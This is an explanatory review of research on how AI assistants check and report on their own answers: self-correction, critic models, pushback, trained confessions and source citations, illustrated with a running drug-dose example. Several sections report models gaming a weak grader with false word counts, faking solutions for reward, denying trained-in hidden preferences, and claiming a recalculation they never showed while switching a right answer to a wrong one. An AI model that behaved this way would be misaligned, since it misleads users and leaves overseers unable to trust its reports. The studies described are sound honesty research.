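In early work on critiques, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people noticed more flaws in an answer when they read a model's critiques of it than when they worked alone. Getting models to revise their own answers proved harder, and Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

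Part of the trouble is that models often leave errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's text. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by comparing how models respond to the same error in each. Tsui's measure of this blind spot was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and adding the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognize many of these errors but seldom checked for them.

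A developer could exploit this by showing the draft to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work. This would catch only errors that the model recognizes in other people's text. If the model has wrongly learned that labetalol starts at 500 mg, it will accept that dose regardless of who it is told wrote the draft.

### Training a model to check its own work

Training a model to give better answers doesn't reliably make it better at checking them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each version then judged solutions written by another model.

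| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The largest model solved almost as many test problems after training to check (38.4%) as after training to solve (38.9%), and after training to check it wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem.

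However, Chen and colleagues discard any question on which all the model's sampled solutions are wrong, because it offers little to learn from. The model therefore never practises on mistakes it makes every time.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and grade them honestly. When they asked an earlier version to do both in one reply, it tended to call its proofs correct even where a separate checker easily found flaws. Their training has four stages:

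1. Mathematicians score a set of proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. A checker model learns to list a proof's problems and predict its score. It earns more the closer it comes to the experts' score.
3. A second checker learns to judge whether the listed problems really exist, and its verdict multiplies the first checker's reward.
4. The proof-writing model learns to follow each proof with its own assessment, and the checkers grade both parts.

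Without the third stage, a checker could earn full marks by correctly giving a bad proof a low score but inventing the reason. Adding this stage raised the average quality of the checker's analyses, as rated by the second checker, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

In the last stage, the reward for a reply in the right format is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the assessment

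The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the self-assigned score and the checker's. With full marks for the quality of the assessment, the rewards are:

| Proof | Self-assigned score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

The training reward is always higher for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and highest for a correct proof. After training, when the model could not complete a proof, it typically identified the real gaps. With many rounds of checking and rewriting, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

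Medical facts are less suited to this kind of training than proofs, because a proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to find its flaw. If a model writes "The usual starting dose is 500 mg" and the dose is wrong, nothing in the sentence shows the error, so rereading it helps only if the model can recall the right dose on the second attempt.

### Critiques that find faults, and invent them

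OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to train critiques for people to read. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4 model to comment on ChatGPT's code:

1. Contractors insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote and describe it as if they had caught it in a review. They are asked to confirm that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
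2. Models write several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors, who know where the bug is, rank the critiques.
4. The rankings train a reward model, which in turn trains the critic.
5. When the trained critic is in use, software searches over 28 samples for the critique with the best reward score, plus a bonus for each passage that it comments on.

The inserted bug gives the contractors a known error to check each critique against. Without it, they would have to judge every claim in a critique by themselves, and they might miss the same bugs as the critic. In code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time. The trained critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked as flawless, and most of those answers were for tasks that did not involve code.

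The bonus for each comment controls a trade-off. Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and more claims about bugs that don't exist.

Models can very often report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks and asked whether each program met its requirements. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, one of the three task sets.

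| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

In the longest version, the model had to give its verdict before explaining or fixing anything. Merely telling GPT-4o to explain and fix a faulty program made it much more likely to call a program faulty.

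A lay user who gets a warning would want to know what is wrong and what the right answer is, but asking GPT-4o for both made its warnings less reliable. If one program in ten were faulty, then by the first section's formula, 29% of the programs it rejected would be faulty when it gave only a verdict, and 13% when it also gave an explanation and a fix. It would miss almost no faulty programs when it gave all three, but it missed only 2.4% of them with a verdict alone.

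Lay users would also find the invented faults hard to dismiss. Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for rejecting a correct program cited a supposed logic error, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. A critic might similarly object that an answer on labetalol "fails to adjust the dose for body weight", and the patient could not know whether this is necessary.

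*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which some models invented far fewer faults than others. Of 15 correct database queries, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called 47% defective and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, but OpenAI's o3-mini accepted them all. With so few queries, the differences were not statistically significant. These models are also well behind current ones, so a developer would have to measure how often any new critic invents faults.

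### Asking "Are you sure?"

A user can ask the assistant to recheck its answer by asking whether it is sure. If the assistant then changes its answer, the change may look like a correction, but it can equally replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested four kinds of pushback, including a bare "Are you sure?", on a Qwen and a Llama model. The models changed a right first answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but changed a wrong first answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. Suppose an assistant with the Qwen model's rates gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. Questioning every answer would lose about 376 right answers and correct about 13 wrong ones, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 54%.

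Larger models do better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found that the rates of switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right became equal at about 7 to 8 billion parameters. But equal rates still do harm when most answers are right. If the assistant above switched 20% of the time in both directions, it would lose 180 right answers and correct only 20 wrong ones.

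Frontier models differ in how they respond when a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared replays of conversations with and without an objection. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. The model changed wrong answers far more often than right ones, so the changes were useful.

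Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite opinion. In one case, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation. When the user objected, it said it had recalculated, but it showed no work and gave a new, wrong value. A user who believed this would have taken it for a careful correction.

How a user phrases the objection matters too. On moral questions, which have no agreed right answer, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a contrary opinion than when the user didn't object. A mild challenge that stated no opinion raised the rate by only 5 points. "I thought it was 100 mg" and "Are you sure?" may therefore produce different answers to the same question. The labetalol patient can't tell from a changed answer whether the model has found an error or is just deferring to the user.

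### A separate reward for honesty

An assistant has little incentive to point out a flaw if doing so lowers the score of its answer. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this conflict by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
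2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and objective that the answer should have met, including unstated ones. For each, it says whether the answer met it and gives the evidence. It then lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the training of the report, so an admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

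The reward model scores only how convincing the report is, so no one has to supply the right answer or mark where the model broke a rule. The method therefore relies on honest reports being easier to make convincing than false ones.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking gets more reward on average. If denying the trick in its report would also fool the grader half the time, the model gets more reward by admitting it whenever an honest admission convinces the grader more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick, and the grader only has to check one stated fault instead of searching the whole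 program.

OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak grader. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put a label such as "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader often accepted it. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. In one letter from an imaginary chef, the model labeled its sentences with false counts and then reported that it had not met the required word counts.

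On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the chance that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This figure is out of all cases, so the share of failures that the model didn't confess depends on how often it failed. That share would be about one in eleven if the model failed in half of all cases, and nearly half if it failed in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the untrained version more often wrote that it was unsure whether it had, while the trained version more often named the objective it had failed to meet. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference.

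### Mistakes the model doesn't know it made

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missing confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognize its mistake. Confessions are therefore much better at revealing mistakes the model can recognize than false information it treats as correct.

An honest report could catch the error in the chef's letter, because the model could count the words in its own sentences and see that the labels were false. It would miss the error in the labetalol answer if the model believes that labetalol starts at 500 mg. The report would then list "state the usual starting dose" as an objective and mark it as met, and a grader with the same false belief would reward it.

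The list of uncertainties could help when the model is unsure of a dose. If the model gives 500 mg in only half of its attempts, an honest report should list that dose as uncertain. But Barak and colleagues warn that a report with fixed fields may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

A self-report can still reveal more than a reader could find in the answer. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of weights to a model and switched them on only after the model had answered, to have it review its own answer. They tested this method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that earlier researchers had trained to follow invented preferences, such as mentioning countries' populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so.

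| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Good answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The altered model, asked directly | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The altered model with the added weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model had only the text to judge from and missed more than half of the bad answers. The added weights gave access to what the altered model had learned about the invented preferences. But Dietz and colleagues selected training examples in which the model seemed aware of its misbehavior, so their results provide little evidence about sincere mistakes.

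Whether a model admits even a plain failure can depend on chance in training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a puzzle in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They took a small Qwen model that already reported some of its failures and trained it 20 times, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The runs differed only in their random choices. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

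Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. They note that rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI does, also works, but only while the model still sometimes makes them. Gemma and Phi models varied less in smaller tests. Still, a developer who retrains an assistant to improve its answers can't assume that it will admit failures as often as before.

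### False confessions and repeated omissions

Models also confess to things they haven't done. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked ordinary models about bad habits, such as inventing citations, that other researchers had deliberately trained into special versions. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to four of these habits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

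A model's confession can be detailed and still false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison model that had no implanted habit but still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals. The question largely determined the details. Likewise, if a worried patient asks "Did you make that dose up?", a model might say yes even if the dose was correct.

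A model may deny its bad habits when asked about them in general terms. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do with what they do. It found a correlation of only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Asking an assistant how often it invents facts is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

A self-report can also repeat the omissions of the answer it accompanies. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a data query had never returned, each followed by a question that only the missing data could answer. The model had to answer the question and then fill in a record with a place for anything unresolved. The record mentioned the missing data in all 30 cases where the answer did, and in none of the 70 where the answer did not.

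Yet the model could detect the problem. When Rocchia asked it directly whether any query had left data missing, it said yes for every log. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the original request, without asking for a record, cut the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9, though most of the answers that mentioned it still used the old data. Rocchia's model wrote its record in the same reply and had no special training for it, so trained confessions may do better. Still, the result suggests that a specific question can bring out a problem that an empty field labeled "unresolved" does not.

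### What readers do with critiques and explanations

The best evidence that critiques help people comes from trained raters. The raters in the study by Saunders and colleagues came from the same pool that had produced the critic's training data. With critiques, they found more flaws in about the same time and rated the answers lower. The CriticGPT contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals.

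When these contractors worked with CriticGPT, they wrote more thorough critiques than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model produced by itself. They often deleted the model's comments, but the labetalol patient couldn't filter a critique in this way.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested 80 online workers, who are much closer to lay users. Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

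| What workers saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Workers took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers were less accurate with its explanation than with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so workers would have scored slightly higher by accepting every explanation.

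Another group of workers saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. They were less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but were no more accurate overall than those who read the Wikipedia paragraphs. One reason may be that a model told to argue against a true claim has to produce an argument even if there is no good one. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it, the opposing explanation counted proposed missions as visits. It also used the fact that Neptune has 14 moons as evidence against the claim, although this supports it.

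Each group had only 16 people, and the explanations came from GPT-3.5. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but their wrong arguments may also be more convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. A later correction reversed its effect, which is some reason to think a correct critique can undo the harm of a wrong answer. But an invented critique might be just as effective at talking people out of a right answer.

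Confessions lack even this kind of evidence. OpenAI's two posts report scores from judge models but no test with lay users, and Dietz and colleagues designed their reviews not to be shown to users. A confession that marks every objective as met could do harm if it accompanied a wrong labetalol dose. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues mistook a high confidence rating for proof that the answer had been double-checked, and a list of passed checks would encourage the same mistake.

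## Source citations: whether they support the claim and whether people open them

The same model writes both the labetalol answer and the critique of it, so both can contain the same mistake. A citation lets the patient check the answer against a separate source. If the assistant gives a starting dose of 500 mg and links to the drug's label, the patient can open the label, see that the starting dose is 100 mg and catch the error without knowing anything about the drug. This works only if the linked page covers the dose and the patient opens it.

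A citation doesn't mark an answer as doubtful the way a hedge or a low confidence percentage does, so it helps readers catch errors mainly when they open the source and compare it with the answer. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), four AI search engines each answered 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Of the 2,848 replies, 91% contained citations, with an average of nine in each of those replies. When nearly every reply has links, their presence gives a reader little reason to suspect one answer more than another.

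### How sources get into an answer

An assistant with web search usually attaches sources in five steps.

1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from memory.
2. If it searches, it writes one or more queries and may refine them after the first results.
3. A search engine returns pages, and software adds text from them to the model's input.
4. The model writes the answer and marks which page each sentence draws on.
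5. The interface turns the marks into links.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it got back about 43 links per request and cited four.

Whether the patient sees any sources depends first on whether the model runs a search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 requests to several models. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health questions led to a search less often than travel questions did.

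Searching didn't always make answers more accurate. When GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, a judge model rated its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 on the same requests when the researchers turned search off. Claude's rating was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

Some systems work in the opposite order. The model writes from memory, and software then looks for a page to match each sentence. The page it finds may resemble the sentence without confirming it. For example, the software might match a sentence that gives labetalol's starting dose as 500 mg to a page that gives it as 100 mg. If the search finds no match, a developer could have the system flag the sentence.

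### Training a model to show its evidence

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, was an early model that learned to cite web pages. It first learned by imitating people who answered questions using a text-only browser, where they searched, opened pages and copied out passages. Raters then compared pairs of answers along with the copied passages, which let them judge an answer without researching the question themselves. OpenAI used the raters' choices to train a reward model, which picked the best of several answers.

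DeepMind's 2022 model GopherCite had to support its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed both tests. About 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions passed, as did 67% of its answers to questions that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the rates rose to 90% and 80%.

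Human ratings are expensive, so later methods use software to check support. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) uses models that check whether a passage supports a sentence. The main model writes answers with citations, the checking model filters out those that fail, and the main model trains on the rest. According to the paper, better citations do not necessarily make an answer more factual, since a correctly cited passage can itself be wrong.

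Amani and colleagues note that recent systems learn the whole search process through reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward the model for putting the right link next to the right sentence. For example, the model can give the correct dose of a drug but cite a page that doesn't mention the dose.

### Measuring support in a five-sentence answer

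Citation support means the cited source backs the sentence it accompanies. Coverage is the share of sentences with at least one citation. The invented answer below shows how the two can differ.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Do they back it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labetalol lowers blood pressure. | Drug label | Yes |
| The usual starting dose is 500 mg twice daily. | Drug label | No, the label gives 100 mg |
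| Your doctor may raise the dose later. | Hospital page, pharmacy page | Yes, both |
| Too much can make your blood pressure drop too far. | Drug label, page on another drug | Only the label |
| Most people soon get used to the tablets. | None | No source to check |

Four of the five sentences have a citation, so coverage is 80%. Four of the six citations back their sentence, so the support rate is 67%. A stricter measure is the share of all sentences backed by at least one of their own citations, which is three in five, or 60%. Like the faithfulness score for hedges, these measures give no extra weight to the dose.

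A developer who rewarded the support rate alone would also teach the model to remove labels from sentences their sources don't support. The model could raise its support rate from 67% to 80% by removing the label from the dose sentence, but the dose would still be wrong, and the patient would lose the link most likely to expose the error. A reward that includes coverage discourages this, because coverage would fall to 60%.

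Readers who open the failed citation in the second row find the right dose, but those who don't may trust the stated dose more because the answer cites a drug label.

### Invented sources and sources that don't back the claim

The most basic failure is a link to a page that never existed. Amani and colleagues found that 1% to 2% of the citations in their study were invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher rates, from 3% to 13%, for commercial models and for agents that search repeatedly and write long reports. Software can catch many of these links by trying to open them.

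According to the paper, tests of citation support usually assume that the cited pages exist. If 13% of an assistant's links were invented and 94% of the rest supported their claims, 82% of all its links would support their claims (0.87 × 0.94).

Real sources that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect, because someone has to read the source. Estimates of how often this happens vary across audits. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and research agents and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The paper on reference hallucinations cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

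Amani and colleagues got a lower figure by splitting each answer into single claims. The citation directly after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of claims. This count seems to include claims with no citation, so it is more comparable to the 60% in the invented example than to the 67%.

Many of the other claims had support elsewhere. Some were supported by a page that the answer cited for a different sentence. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% were supported by pages that the search found but the answer didn't cite. A patient could therefore open the link beside a correct dose, find nothing about the dose, and wrongly conclude that the assistant made it up.

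At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned. These claims were also the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims the adjacent citation supported. A failed support check is therefore a usable sign of error, but readers don't see the result, and a link looks the same whether or not it supports its sentence.

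*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three models unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real papers. One judge model rated 37% of the papers as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as not supporting it. A second judge model rated 11% as not supporting it. The researchers found no link between citing a wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so readers can't spot bad citations by looking for bad answers. These rates may overstate the problem for the labetalol patient, because a question about a drug dose is much easier to source than an unsolved research question.

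A mismatch between an answer and its cited source can be subtle enough to mislead a careful reader. In January 2024, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) collected an answer from Google's AI search that recommended a tetanus and diphtheria booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26. The article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. A 40-year-old who read only the answer would think the advice didn't apply to them.

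### Weak sources

A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong. Checking that the page supports the claim can't catch this error, and a lay user may not be able to either.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had five experts review answers about the European Union from a public information service that was preparing for Iceland's referendum on accession talks. In 65 of the 187 web-search answers reviewed (35%), the experts flagged at least one source, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Neither an answer's fluency nor its fit to the question indicated whether its sources were sound.

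The model already had instructions to prefer reputable sources. Adding a list of trusted sites only raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. The researchers also limited the system to about 670 articles that the service had vetted. Experts flagged these sources much less often, and only for being out of date (the articles were from 2011 to 2013), but the system often had to decline to answer. A vetted collection might work better for drug doses, because official labels cover the drugs that patients ask about.

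Einarsson and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit of news citations by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, in which eight AI answer engines got the citation wrong in most tests. Einarsson and colleagues think such failures are becoming rarer as models improve, but they see no similar improvement in the quality of the sources cited. They describe a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and found AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day.

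Website owners have good reasons to compete for citations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys research on how to get a page cited. It finds the strongest evidence for two factors, the page's relevance to the query and the position of its text in the material the model receives, neither of which depends on whether the page is correct.

*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) recorded the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited for mental health questions in June and July 2026. It classified 15,942 citations by type of publisher but did not test whether the pages supported the claims. In English, government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of citations. On questions about medication, the commercial share rose to 33.7%. Some commercial sites may sell the drugs they describe, though the doses they give may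 still be correct.

Answers about medication also had the most citations, with a mean of 44. Much of that mean is due to a few very long lists from ChatGPT. The typical reply to any kind of question had about ten citations, which is still more than most patients would open.

### How often people open a source

The largest set of click data comes from the Pew Research Center, which followed nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% of the time when it didn't. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. The Decoder's headline incorrectly gives this as 1% of users.

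The summaries may not have caused the whole drop in clicks from 15% to 8%. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries and got an AI answer for 49% of questions, but for only 4% of searches for a particular website. People looking for a particular website nearly always click a result, so searches without a summary would get more clicks even if summaries had no effect. This doesn't affect the 1% figure, which comes only from visits with a summary.

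In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems. They asked the students to judge how accurate each answer was, but didn't mention the sources. Students hovered over references and clicked on them less than 25% of the time on every system. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor.

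People opened sources more often in two studies that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. One was an online quiz with 308 participants. In the other, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT.

| Setting | People | How often they opened a source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday Google searches | 900 | 1% of visits with an AI summary |
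| Students judging ChatGPT's answers | 12 | About 12% |
| Paid online quiz | 308 | 26% of answers with sources |
| Thinking aloud in a study session | 16 | 64% |

The four studies count clicks differently, but people open sources much more often when they have to answer a question correctly, and most often when they have to explain their thinking. Experiments therefore probably overestimate how often people check sources in everyday use. If people open a source for one answer in a hundred, links can help them catch at most about one error in a hundred, however good the sources are.

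A low click rate doesn't always mean people are careless, since few need a source for a film's release date. Pew's overall figure combines all kinds of searches, so it doesn't show how often people check the source for something like a drug dose.

### Links as a reason to believe

Unopened links can still influence a reader. Li and Aral showed nine AI search answers to each of 4,927 US adults, a sample designed to be nationally representative. They rated each answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, using a seven-point scale. One group of 785 people saw the answers with references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. References raised the average rating by 0.09 points, as if about one person in eleven had given a rating one point higher. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. It was not statistically significant on the questions about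 vaccines and healthcare.

The researchers also report that references raised trust even when they were invalid, but their experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that one bad link among good ones does little to reduce trust. In three of the answers each person saw, they replaced one link with a broken or unrelated one and left the text and other links unchanged. Ratings of these answers were 0.02 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance, but only someone who opened that link could have noticed the problem. The experiment didn't test whether people would trust an answer whose sources were all fake.

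In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants ask questions and gave them a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the citations and how much they said they trusted the answers. Citations raised trust significantly, even when they were random.

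Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. They may have become more skeptical after finding irrelevant pages, but participants chose whether to check, so those who already had doubts may have been more likely to click. Ding and colleagues expected lower trust among checkers because they treat checking as a form of monitoring, and people monitor less when they trust someone. Either way, people who are reassured by a random citation are less likely to find out that it is random.

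### When sources change people's answers

Kim and colleagues tested whether people ended up with the right answer, which neither of these trust experiments did. They gave each of 308 participants eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta gave a prepared answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

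The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two use those figures to calculate how often participants would be right overall if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People right, Theta at 50% | People right, Theta at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
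| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, participants accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants accept more of both. Sources without an explanation reduced overreliance (accepting wrong answers) by 10 points and also reduced underreliance (rejecting right answers), as an error flag should.

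But most assistants give some explanation with their answers. When an explanation was already present, adding sources lowered the acceptance of wrong answers only from 82.8% to 76.9%. Removing the explanation would reduce overreliance further, but people would also reject more right answers. Based on these figures, people would end up with more right answers from sources and an explanation together than from sources alone, unless the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time.

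When Theta was wrong, most people gave the wrong answer even after opening a source. They opened at least one source for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources, and answered correctly in 37% of those cases. When they opened none, they answered correctly 24% of the time. Overall, people answered correctly about 27% of the time with sources and 19.5% without them. The linked pages were relevant, but participants had to search a whole page for the one fact that mattered.

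Participants chose whether to open sources, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The difference between 37% and 24% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of opening a source. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 did so every time they could.

Some participants treated the links themselves as evidence. One wrote that sources made the answers feel more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. Judging answers by whether they have links would work poorly with real assistants, since about nine in ten replies from AI search engines include citations and many of those citations don't support the claim.

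Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so participants could also notice these errors without leaving the page. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A lay user can compare those two numbers. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

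### Evidence that readers don't have to look for

Several experiments have shown people the evidence directly. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowdworkers chose which of two answers to a question they trusted more, where one answer was objectively better. They chose first without any explanation, then again with accurate information about each answer's sources or about how fully it covered the topic. They might see, for instance, the passages behind the better answer and a notice that the other one had "no traceable origin". They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 after seeing this information.

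This nearly doubled the number of good choices, but the notice on the weaker answer was a plain warning, and the workers may have responded to that rather than to the passages. Six of them produced 60% of the judgments, so the results depend heavily on a few people. On questions of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, workers tended to dismiss sources as unnecessary.

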